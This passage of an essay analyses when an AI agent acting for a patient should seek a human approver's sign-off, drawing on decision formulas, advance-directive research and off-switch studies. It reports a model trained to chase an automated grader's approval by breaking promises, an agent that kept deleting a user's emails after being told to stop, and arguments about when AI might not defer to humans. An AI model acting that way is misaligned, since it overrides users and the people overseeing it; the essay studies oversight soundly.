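Suppose Ruth wants 90% of the proposals, the approver judges 68% of both wanted and unwanted proposals correctly, *b* is 1 and requests impose no burden. The condition becomes 0.068*L* > 0.288, so *L* must exceed about 4.2. An approver who is wrong about a third of the time is therefore worth having if a bad action does more than about four times as much harm as a good one does good. If Ruth wants only 80% of the proposals, *L* must exceed about 1.9. If each request imposes a burden equal to a tenth of a good action's benefit, the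 threshold in the 90% case rises from about 4.2 to 5.7.

The 68% is only an illustration, because the medical surrogates' overall agreement with patients doesn't determine *s* or *t*. The stroke surrogates agreed with 96% of patients, but they refused four treatments the patients wanted and only one they didn't. An approver with that record helps only if *L* is more than 4 times *b*, so it is hardly better than the 68% approver. The careful approver was only 89% accurate, but refused ten good proposals and stopped four bad ones, and so helps if *L* is more than 2.5 times *b*.

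Ruth could also forbid the agent to do this kind of thing at all. Blocking everything is worth zero, so the gate is better only if its own average value is positive, which puts an upper limit on *L*. For the 68% approver, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the limits are:

| Share of proposals Ruth wants | Gate beats allowing everything if *L* is above | Gate beats blocking everything if *L* is below |
|---|---|---|
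| 80% | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 19 |
| 95% | 8.9 | 40 |
| 99% | 47 | 210 |

As the agent improves, the same approver remains useful only for actions where mistakes are more serious. If the agent is nearly always right about taxis, most of the taxi bookings the approver blocks will be good ones, but requiring approval for bank transfers may still be worthwhile because those mistakes are more serious.

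Approving by coin toss is never useful. When *q* is 90%, the coin beats allowing everything once *L* is above 9, but by then the average proposal does more harm than good, so blocking everything is better still. An approver can beat both alternatives at some value of *L* only if *s* + *t* is more than 1.

### When the agent and the approver make the same mistakes

So far we have assumed that Daniel is equally likely to catch any bad proposal. But he and the agent may go wrong for the same reason. Suppose half of the agent's bad proposals come from an out-of-date calendar that Daniel also relies on. He stops none of those and 68% of the others, so *t* falls to 0.34. With *q* at 90%, he now beats both allowing everything and blocking everything only if *L* is between about 8.5 and 9.3. Ruth should therefore want him as her approver for almost no kind of action, even though he judges all other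 proposals as well as before.

A less perceptive approver can be more useful if they have a separate source of information. If Ruth's friend phones the ward and catches half of all bad proposals, including half of those caused by the calendar, her *t* is 0.5. An approver who reads only the agent's own summary of a proposal is likely to have Daniel's problem, however carefully they read it.

### Approve, refuse or ask

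For a single request, Daniel needs the probability *p* that Ruth wants this particular action. Approving is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average and refusing is worth zero, so he should approve if:

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *b*)

He may also be able to ask her. If contacting her costs *k* and she gives a reliable answer in time, a wanted action goes ahead and an unwanted one doesn't, which is worth *pb* − *k*. That is better than refusing if *k* is less than *pb*, and better than approving if *k* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*. So he should ask if *k* is less than the smaller of the two:

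*k* < min(*pb*, (1 − *p*)*L*)

Suppose first that Ruth has lifted her $500 limit for the flight. If she wants the direct flight, avoiding the connection might be worth $400 to her, so she gains $150 after paying the extra $250. If she doesn't want it this time, perhaps because she feels well and would rather have the money, avoiding the connection might be worth only $50, so she loses $200. Daniel should then approve if he is more than 200 ÷ 350, or 57%, sure that she wants it. He estimated 92% from ten direct flights in a row, so he should approve.

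Asking Ruth first is better still if the interruption would bother her less than losing about $17, which is the remaining chance of a mistake (about 8%) times $200. A text while she is awake would bother her much less than that, so he should send one. Waking her the night after an operation would probably bother her more, so he should just book the flight.

These numbers assume that the agent would book the connection if Daniel refused. If refusing meant flying a day later and paying $150 for a hotel, approving would look $150 better in either case. The gain would rise to $300, the loss would fall to $50, and he would need to be only 14% sure.

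Software designers have used the same reasoning. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing below one threshold, opened the calendar above another, and asked the user in between. Users could set both thresholds directly. If contacting Ruth costs $10, Daniel's range for asking runs from about 7% to 95%, but Ruth could set her own thresholds by telling him, "Text me unless you're almost certain."

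Doctors use the approval rule to decide whether to treat someone who may not have the disease, but they often demand more certainty than it requires. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the calculated threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis is around a 2–3% chance of disease, while most physicians say they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. This may be because doctors mind harm they cause by treating more than harm they allow by not treating. In a study from Rwanda, counting cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. Approvers who fear blame may also demand more certainty than the rule requires.

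Daniel can use the rule to check whether he is really acting on Ruth's wishes. If he is 92% sure that she wants the direct flight and still refuses for her sake, he must think the loss from a mistake is at least 11 times the gain. With a gain of $150, the loss would be at least $1,650 on a $600 ticket. He would have trouble defending that number, so he is probably refusing for some reason other than her wishes.

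### If "wanted" means something else

The formulas also work if *p* is the probability that an action is good for Ruth, or that she has authorised it. Under either definition, Daniel's estimates and his reasons for contacting her would change.

| Daniel's question | His estimate | Without asking | Worth spending to reach Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she want the direct flight? | 92% | Approve | Up to about $17 |
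| Is it good for her? | 40% | Refuse | Very little, if he only asks what she wants |
| Has she authorised it? | 0%, with her limit in force | Refuse | Up to about $138 |

The 40% is a guess that takes her thin savings into account. To keep the comparison simple, the gain and loss are still $150 and $200, so Daniel still needs 57% to approve. Asking Ruth whether she wants the flight won't help him much. Suppose she would say yes 95% of the time if it was good for her and 85% if it wasn't. Her yes would raise his estimate only to 43%, and he would still refuse. He should instead ask what she is saving for, since that answer could change his mind.

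The rule for asking does not work for authorisation. With *p* at zero, Daniel would never contact Ruth if he followed it, because the rule counts her answer as information about something already settled. But if she said yes to $600, her answer would itself authorise the flight. The value of contacting her therefore depends on the chance that she would say yes. If that chance is 92%, contacting her is worth up to 0.92 × $150, or about $138. So Daniel should go to much more trouble to reach her if he respects her limit than if he relies on his prediction.

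The approver's accuracy also depends on what counts as a good action. A reviewer who compares prices with Ruth's limit might be right 98% of the time about what she has authorised. With *q* at 90%, requiring that reviewer's approval helps even if a bad action does only a fifth as much harm as a good one does good. But if Ruth's complaint is that she keeps missing flights she wanted, the same reviewer's accuracy, *s*, may be low.

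### An off switch in someone else's hands

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar model to study when an AI system has a reason to let a human stop it. A robot, which can be any AI system, is considering an action worth *U* to a human. She knows *U* and the robot doesn't, but it aims to do what is best for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch.

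If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 90% chance of gaining her 1 and a 10% chance of losing her 5. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.9, because she will stop the bad action. If she is right only 68% of the time, waiting is worth 0.612 − 0.16 = 0.452, barely more than acting at once. This is the gate model with no penalty per request, from the agent's side.

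The robot benefits from waiting because the human's decision depends on *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast her with lightning, which could also switch the robot off but would do so whether the action was good or bad. When the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is:

Δ = *σ*²E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

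In this formula, *π* is the probability that the human allows the action, *π*′ is how fast that probability rises as *U* rises, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. If her decisions don't depend on *U*, *π*′ is zero and the robot can't gain by waiting.

In the game, the human with the switch is also the one whose utility counts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left a second human to future work. If Daniel holds the switch and *U* is still what the action is worth to Ruth, it isn't enough for him to be rational, because he could be following his own preferences perfectly. His veto is useful to the extent that it depends on Ruth's preferences. He would stop a payment to a scammer, which they would both hate, so the agent should expect Ruth to gain if it waits for him. But if he refuses direct flights whether she slightly prefers them or dreads connections,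 the agent learns nothing from his decision about how much a direct flight is worth to her.

Daniel's mistakes may also be worse than those in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, where the human errs mostly when little is at stake. That human allows an action of value *U* with probability 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. She wrongly refuses an action worth *β* 27% of the time, but one worth three times as much only 5% of the time. Daniel is no less likely to refuse a direct flight when it matters more to Ruth, because he doesn't share her feelings about connections.

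This is no reason for the agent to bypass Daniel. Ruth may have put him in charge, and the agent's own idea of what she wants may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a case where a human shouldn't have the off switch, a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. But the toddler's parents or the car's designers can decide that in advance. Likewise, if Daniel is a bad judge of flights, Ruth should be the one to take flight approvals away from him.

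When the agent should ask also depends on what information each side has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system has code for deleting files. Only the human can see whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI system can see which of the two the code is for. Running old code gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. Running new code loses 5 on the old system and gains 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. If the AI system always asks, the human can't tell which code she is approving, so her best policy is to allow it only on the new system, for an average gain of 1. If the AI system runs old code without asking and asks about new code, the average gain is 1.75.

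Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human's information adds nothing to the AI system's, the system has an optimal plan in which it never asks the human. Daniel is in that position if all he knows about a booking is what the agent told him. The proof assumes that asking has no downside and that both sides want the same outcome. An agent with a hidden commission from an airline would not want what Daniel wants, so he should look for information of his own, for example by checking the fare on another site.

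### Obeying an approver who makes mistakes

The agent could still have reason to think Daniel is wrong after he answers. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that takes orders from a human who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. They proved that if the robot has a correct model of her, learning her preferences from her orders and acting on its best estimate works at least as well on average as always obeying. Always obeying is the best policy only if she never makes mistakes.

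The result depends on the robot's model of what the human might care about. In simulations, robots whose models left out some things that mattered to the human disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Models that included irrelevant things were much safer. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

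If the orders come from Daniel, a robot that treats them as evidence of "the human's preferences" will learn Daniel's preferences and get better at correcting his slips to match them. Suppose he absent-mindedly approves a taxi that Ruth wanted. The robot might cancel it, concluding that he meant to refuse. It would do better to assume that Daniel is trying to choose for Ruth, but it couldn't tell from his refusals alone whether she dislikes taxis or he does.

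*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a related reason why an AI system might not defer to humans: it might not be certain to learn their actual preferences by doing so. That doubt is justified when Daniel is approving actions for Ruth. An agent with access to her past bookings has better evidence of her preferences, but it may not know the reason for today's refusal, such as a call from her doctor. The agent should obey Daniel and tell him that she has booked direct ten times in a row. If he still refuses, it can include the refusal in her weekly message.

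### What an agent learns from approvals

If a developer trains an agent on approvals, Daniel's preferences can affect flights he never sees, because each decision becomes a training example labelled as allowed or refused. Unless the developer records who made each decision and what they were trying to achieve, the agent learns from Daniel's refusals that direct flights are bad, even though the refusals show only that he wouldn't approve them.

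Some AI safety researchers have proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they expect an overseer to rate most highly after long thought. The overseer doesn't have to write down a goal in advance, and a careless overseer would probably get a lazy agent rather than a dangerous one. But the agent adopts the overseer's standard. If Daniel is the overseer and rates flights by his own taste, Ruth's agent will choose the connecting flights he prefers before he has refused anything. To avoid this, Daniel would have to rate actions by what Ruth wants, or the agent would have to predict Ruth's ratings instead.

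Yes-or-no approvals also leave out how much is at stake. Suppose Daniel would approve one action with 95% probability and another with 90%, but the first would be ruinous in the cases where he would refuse it. An agent that maximises only its chance of approval would pick the first.

Training can also teach a model to pursue approval itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In such training, an automated grader scores the model's work. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed the two. Both copies were given a coding task that made them choose between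 keeping a promise and finishing the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A grader that scores a model throughout a long training run has far more influence than a brother who approves forty requests a week, so these results don't show that Ruth's agent would start working for Daniel. They do suggest how a developer could check whether it has. Højmark and colleagues point out that when the grader rewards what people intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows people's intentions. Similarly, an agent that has learned to please Daniel will seem loyal to Ruth on every proposal that both of them would approve, so the developer has to look at the taxis and direct flights,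 where Ruth and Daniel disagree.

Training the agent on Daniel's approvals would also change the gate. The agent would stop proposing the bad actions he catches, which is an improvement, but the remaining bad proposals would mostly be ones he misses, so *t* would fall towards zero. It would also stop proposing the good actions he refuses, so *s* would rise towards 1. Daniel would approve nearly everything, so the gate would prevent almost no harm, yet each request would still incur *c*. Ruth would no longer get direct flights, because her agent would have stopped suggesting them, but the developer might take the high approval rate as proof that the agent had learned what she wants.

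## Deciding in advance: directives for patients and standing rules for agents

Ruth can keep direct flights among her agent's proposals by telling the agent what she wants before it learns anything from Daniel. She could set a standing rule, which decides in advance whether the agent may take a class of actions, may not take them, or must refer them to a human. Patients have written similar instructions for decades, and some researchers who have studied the results want hospitals to stop promoting such instructions.

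### Instructions, values and a named person

Advance directives come in three kinds, which people often combine. A living will gives instructions about treatment, such as not to use a ventilator if the patient is in a permanent coma. A values statement describes what matters to the patient, such as staying independent, and leaves others to work out which treatment fits. A proxy directive, usually called a durable power of attorney for health care in American law, names the person who should decide. Ruth's $500 limit is an instruction, and "I'd rather arrive rested than save money" would be a statement of values. She made Daniel something like a proxy when she asked him to approve her agent's actions.

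*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* gives two reasons to rank a directive above a prediction. One is that a directive is better evidence, because the patient actually formed the preference and expressed it. The other comes from Buchanan and Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A woman who leaves her house to her niece in a will is deciding who gets it, not offering evidence about who should, so her executor can't give it to her son instead, even if he seems the more likely choice.

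On this view, Daniel can't treat Ruth's limit as one clue among many and let ten direct flights outweigh it. But the argument holds only if she made a decision about the kind of case he now faces. If she wrote "$500" two years ago while thinking about weekend trips, she may never have decided anything about a journey home from hospital.

### What a living will needs in order to work

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argued that living wills had failed as public policy, though they did not object to proxies. They wrote that for living wills to work, people must have them, know what treatment they will want, and state it accurately. The document must then reach whoever is deciding, and that person must understand and follow it.

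Most people never write an advance directive. When Fagerlin and Schneider were writing, about 18% of Americans had a living will. In one study of dialysis patients, all thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35% had one. Fagerlin and Schneider doubted that persuasion would raise the numbers much, but guided planning in hospital can. In *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, a randomised trial, 34 of the 37 guided patients who answered reported having a directive at discharge, compared with 18 of 54 in the control group. Another 20 guided patients did not answer. An agent's developer can avoid the problem by requiring users to set some rules before the agent starts.

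Getting people to know what they will want is harder. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study in which 201 older people considered differently worded descriptions of the same treatment. They accepted it 12% of the time when the description was negative, 18% when it copied an existing directive, and 30% when it was positive. 77% of them changed their answer at least once.

Researchers disagree about how long such preferences last. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients and reached the opposite conclusion. In ten of those studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

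Much of the disagreement may come from how researchers counted changes. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, and studies with more follow-ups found more unstable patients. Suppose patients have a 15% chance of changing their answer at each follow-up. One follow-up will find a change in 15% of them, but six will find at least one change in 62% (1 − 0.85⁶). A surrogate needs to know the risk that the last recorded answer no longer holds, and the share of patients who ever changed their answer exaggerates that risk.

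Some preferences are more stable than others. Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, and that seriously ill people were more consistent than older people without serious illness. Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between broad values and specific choices. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, at least 80% gave stable ratings to each of five priorities, such as comfort and independence. However, most participants called all five important, which doesn't help a surrogate choose between them. Participants were more divided on the importance of living longer, and only 61% rated it consistently.

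Even someone who knows what they want has to put it into words. Fagerlin and Schneider describe how early living wills were too vague, so later forms became long questionnaires that patients struggled to understand. Then came "values histories", from which doctors were supposed to infer what treatment the patient would want. Teno, Licks and colleagues (1997), in *Do advance directives provide instructions that direct care?*, show that directives seldom guided care. Among 4,804 seriously ill patients at five US hospitals, 569 had a total of 688 directives in their records. Two thirds of these documents were powers of attorney. Only 36 contained specific instructions about life-sustaining treatment, and 22 of those were instructions to forgo it in the patient's current condition. Doctors' treatment matched the instruction in nine cases. In two others, the patient may have changed the directive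 after talking to staff.

A living will can also fail to reach the patient's hospital chart. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a review of the charts of 182 patients who had completed living wills before admission. Only 26% of the charts recorded the directives accurately, and 16% contained the form. A software agent can keep its standing rules with it, but it still has to recognise which actions a rule covers.

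Finally, the person deciding has to use what the patient wrote. Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, assigned 401 patients aged 65 or over and their chosen surrogates to five groups. Surrogates in the control group had no directive to read. In the other four groups, surrogates read a directive based on either medical scenarios or the patient's values, and either discussed it with the patient or didn't. All the surrogates then predicted the patient's wishes about four treatments in nine scenarios. None of the four approaches significantly improved accuracy for any treatment or scenario.

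Discussion did make surrogates feel they understood the patient better when the patient had no earlier directive. A smaller Portuguese trial, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, had slightly more encouraging results on accuracy. Among 58 pairs, agreement improved on eight of 12 questions with a doctor-led discussion and on three of 12 without one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

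Written instructions may be more useful to strangers. Fagerlin and Schneider cite research in which living wills helped emergency doctors who had never met the patients predict their wishes more accurately, but did not help the patients' own primary care doctors. A paid reviewer may therefore gain more from Ruth's instructions than Daniel does.

Fagerlin and Schneider could still imagine recommending a living will to a patient whose situation is plain, whose crisis is close, and whose preferences are specific and strong. Ruth's trip fits that description well. She knows roughly when she is going home, which airports she will use and what the flights cost. They also say that property wills work fairly well because most people have few heirs and lawyers have settled on standard wording. Travel rules are similarly narrow, although "$500" can be ambiguous if the airline charges for a suitcase.

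### Whether directives change treatment

Evidence from a study of deaths is more hopeful. *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (Silveira, Kim and Langa, 2010) used survey answers from people who could report on 3,746 deceased Americans aged 60 and over. Of these Americans, 42.5% had needed someone to make a decision about treatment near the end of life. Among them, 70.3% could no longer decide for themselves, and 67.6% of that group had a directive. Those who had asked for limited care received it in 83.2% of cases, and those who had asked only for comfort care received it in 97.1%.

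These figures have the same weakness as the stroke surrogates' 96% agreement. Almost everyone with a living will had asked for less treatment, so doctors could often have matched the document without reading it. Only ten people had asked for all possible care, and five of them got it. People with living wills were less likely to receive all possible care than people without them, which suggests the documents had some effect. But someone who writes a living will may have a family that would have refused treatment anyway.

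*What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) is much more critical. It relies partly on a 2018 review of 80 systematic reviews, which covered 1,600 original articles. The review found no evidence that planning ahead influenced decisions at the end of life, made treatment more likely to match patients' goals, or led patients or families to think the care was better. According to Catholic Health World, the paper's criticism concerned forms on which people say what treatment they want far into the future.

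Both findings can be true. A person who has firmly decided against intensive care and put that decision in writing may well avoid such care, while a campaign to get everyone to fill in a form produces many documents that nobody can use. Morrison and colleagues' evidence counts mainly against such campaigns. Ruth has a particular trip in mind, so she is more like the person with a firm decision than the one who signs whatever the hospital hands out.

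Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions when they arise, instead of relying on preferences recorded beforehand. Fagerlin and Schneider prefer powers of attorney, partly because a proxy will know things at the time that the patient couldn't have known in advance. That is a good reason for Ruth to name Daniel. But she still has reasons to write down her preferences, since surrogates often misjudge what patients want and may follow their own preferences when they have no other guidance.

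### Whether a past self may bind a changed one

Fagerlin and Schneider set aside a different objection, that perhaps a former self shouldn't be able to bind a later one. The best-known defence of such binding is *Life's Dominion* (1993), by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagines that while she was well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness once she had dementia. In another version, she had given all her property to charity so that none of it could pay for her care.

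Dworkin thinks Margo's earlier decision still has authority. He values autonomy because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer form a view about how her whole life should go, so nothing she says or does now replaces her earlier view. Her critical interests can therefore outweigh her present enjoyment.

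Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that many people have no such overall plan and take life more or less as it comes. She added that healthy people tend to know little about dementia, and may refuse treatment in advance because they can't imagine being content with the condition. Her main objection was that the person who would die untreated is the present Margo, who is enjoying her life. Dresser thought Margo's carers should protect her current interests.

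Better information would answer some of Dresser's worries. Margo could have spent a month volunteering in a care home before signing. But better information would not answer the objection that she is now losing something she enjoys because of an idea of a good life that isn't hers, even if it once was. That objection seems strongest for small daily pleasures, such as the ham that the vegetarian with dementia now enjoys. The case for following an earlier decision is stronger when that decision protected other people. Suppose the same man promised his savings to a disabled grandson and now wants to spend them on daily taxi rides to the sea. His daughter could allow some of the rides and still protect most of the money he promised.

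In English law, the Mental Capacity Act makes an advance refusal of treatment invalid if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. The refusal also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances the person didn't anticipate have arisen and would have affected the decision. These tests were written for medical refusals, but an approver can use them to check a standing rule, so that an agent doesn't keep rejecting ham because of a rule against meat that the person no longer follows.

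A self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, is an instruction that a person expects to resist later. Someone with bipolar disorder might ask, while well, to be treated at the first signs of mania even if he objects then. Dutch mental health law provides for such directives. Following his directive is easier to justify than following Margo's, because he has usually been through earlier episodes and knows the harm they did him. He can also recover and say whether he is glad it was followed.

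It can be hard to tell when the directive applies. A man who buys a motorcycle may be entering a manic episode, or he may just want a motorcycle. If he still has the capacity to decide, the law often lets him withdraw the directive, and anyone who holds him to it could be overriding a sound decision.

Agents make possible a gentler version that doesn't depend on a diagnosis. The man could tell his agent to wait 48 hours and ask his sister before making any purchase above $300. He could cancel the rule whenever he liked, but the cancellation would also take 48 hours.

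Ruth could set a milder rule for the extras she keeps buying under a countdown clock, forbidding her agent to buy anything sold that way. Daniel could then justify a refusal by her rule, without having to imagine what she would choose if there were no clock. He should still let her buy the extras if she asks for them herself after the clock has run out.

### When people write rules for an agent

A standing rule can decide something in advance only if its author is willing to commit to an answer. In August 2026, Yan tested 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry to see whether people commit in this way. They all supervised the same simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond the tasks it had been given.

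One group approved or refused each action. In another, a language model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The rule-writing group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the day's actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

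| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Completion of necessary actions remained high in all three groups. The rules reduced the number of requests, but the time saved was too small to be reliable once Yan included the time people spent setting the rules.

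The rules stopped so little mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 went back to the participants, who approved 133 of them.

The reason the rule writers approved so many of the requests they saw is less clear. Selection could be part of the explanation, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see the request and the more permissive people did. But selection can't explain the whole result, because the group also blocked less overreach in total, even counting automatic blocks. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already been careful, but the study wasn't designed to find the cause.

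"Ask" was a sensible choice for some categories. A participant who chose "never" for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. But both actions that accessed private information were overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing legitimate in the study. Still, 23 of the 35 rule writers chose "ask" for private information. They approved 32 of the 46 resulting requests, and two "allow" rules let through another four actions. In total, 36 of 70 attempts to read private information succeeded (51%), compared with 24 of 68 (35%) among people who decided on each action individually. Choosing "ask" may have seemed reasonable because participants didn't know in advance which requests would come.

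Yan distinguishes what the task authorised from what the participant preferred. Someone might want the agent to ask before booking the airport ride, even though the booking was part of the task. Someone who approves the lounge pass may want it even though it wasn't. So the fact that the rule writers let more actions go beyond the original request doesn't prove that they let through more actions they didn't want. Their results were no closer to the preferences they had stated before the task than the model-review group's results were to theirs.

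This distinction matters even more when someone else approves. Yan's participants supervised an agent that acted for them, so they could authorise an action outside the task by approving it. When Ruth chooses "ask" and the request goes to Daniel, she hands him the decision, but his approval doesn't prove that she wanted or permitted the lounge pass. The study provides no evidence that a third party would approve as often as the participants did.

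The study was also limited because nothing real was at stake and sessions averaged only about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. Yan extended recruitment late in the study and assigned the extra people only to the rule-writing group, which was smaller than the others. Without them, 94 participants remained after exclusions, including only 16 rule writers. These rule writers blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the people who approved everything, so the late recruits don't seem to have caused the result.

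Participants in all three groups felt very much in control, much as Ditto's surrogates could feel better informed without predicting better. Yan suggests that an interface should show people examples of the actions an "ask" rule will send back to them for approval. It could also detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. If those approvals came from Daniel, Ruth should confirm the new rule herself. Otherwise, his habits could become her standing instructions.

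Software has trouble applying broad rules too. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort 120 software tools by capability. If a user had forbidden a category of action, the system would have missed 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the system instead asked about cases where the model wasn't confident, misses fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Half of the ten most difficult tools received different labels when the model sorted them repeatedly.

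### Describing a preference or showing past choices

Ruth could also give the agent her booking history and let it work out the rule. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two ways of communicating a preference. The researchers asked 267 US adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, and then to write instructions for an AI model that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Participants' bonuses could depend on the model's choices, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. One copy of the model, Claude Opus 4.5, received only a person's past choices, and another received only their instructions. The researchers then compared each copy's predictions with 13 new choices by the same person.

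The copy given the person's past choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the copy given written instructions and 65% for the model with no information about the person. Showing the model only two well-chosen decisions made it as accurate as giving it the written instructions.

People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When the model instead wrote the description from a person's 13 choices, a copy using it was right 73% of the time. The model's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. Participants were also poor judges of which method worked better for them. Of those for whom one method was more accurate, 56% picked that method, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

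The gap of three percentage points is small, and the experiment used lotteries. Ruth may find it easier to explain that she hates changing planes than how she feels about an 11% chance of winning. The written instructions worked better for 28% of participants.

The experiment also counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person chose next, so an agent that has watched Ruth buy the bundle of extras three times should predict that she will buy it again, and it will probably be right. Only her complaints reveal that she wishes she wouldn't. Ellis and Huang mention present bias, the tendency to overvalue what is available now, as one reason stated and shown preferences might differ. Ruth's booking history is therefore good evidence of her taste in flights, but it doesn't show which habits she wants to stop.

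When Ruth's history and her instructions conflict, the result may depend on the model. Ellis and Huang gave models both and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did 49% of the time. If Ruth wants her $500 limit to override ten years of bookings, she should write that down too.

### Signed limits on what an agent can pay

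An agent can ignore a written limit. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A payment limit is easier to enforce because a merchant and a payment company also have to cooperate in a purchase, and they can check the limit too.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, does this with digital documents called mandates. If the buyer is present, the agent selects the items and the buyer signs a mandate for those items at a set price. A buyer who will be absent can sign a mandate beforehand that sets conditions, such as a maximum price and a time limit, and the agent can buy once an offer meets them. The signature is cryptographic, so other parties can check who signed the mandate and whether anyone has changed it since.

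Suppose Ruth signs a mandate for a flight home on Friday at up to $500. A merchant that checks the mandate can reject the $600 fare, even if the agent has misunderstood her and Daniel has approved the purchase. If she later disputes a charge, everyone can see what she agreed to. The mandate fits the authority standard well because it replaces a guess about her permission with a record.

But a signature only proves that Ruth agreed to the terms, and the $490 ticket with a night on an airport bench also meets them. The mandate doesn't show whether she would still sign it after learning that she won't leave hospital until Sunday. If Daniel signs for her, the record can show that he approved the purchase, but his approval doesn't prove that she gave him the power to do so.

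### Instructions for Ruth's journey home

Here is what Ruth might write before her operation. In this draft she raises her absolute limit but requires someone to approve fares above $500.

| Item | What Ruth writes |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Book a direct flight if it costs $500 or less. Ask about any connecting flight, and about any fare above $500. Never pay more than $650. Never buy extras sold with a countdown. |
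| Ranked values | Getting home on the day I'm discharged matters most, then flying direct, then saving money. |
| Approver | Ask Daniel. If he doesn't answer within 15 minutes, ask Joan. |
| Standard | Choose what I would choose if I knew what you know. |
| Leeway | You can depart from my ranking if something important has changed since I wrote this. Don't depart from it because you think I'm wasting money. |
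| Contact | Text me before approving a fare above $500 or a connecting flight. If I'm asleep, decide without me. |
| Expiry | These rules end when I get home, or after three weeks if that comes first. |

The limits include firm answers because a rule that only says "ask" leaves the decision open, as Yan's participants showed. They also have to be narrower than "never spend money", which would leave Ruth in the hospital car park. If she had instead written "book anything under $500", the agent could have bought the $350 connecting flight before Daniel saw it. She should also specify that the fare includes bags and taxes, or the agent and Daniel may apply different limits.

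Ruth ranks her values because people in the study of frail older patients called nearly everything important. "Comfort matters to me, and so does money" would be true, but it wouldn't help Daniel decide whether to approve the $600 flight. Under her ranking, he should approve the direct flight if she is asleep and both flights leave on the day she is discharged.

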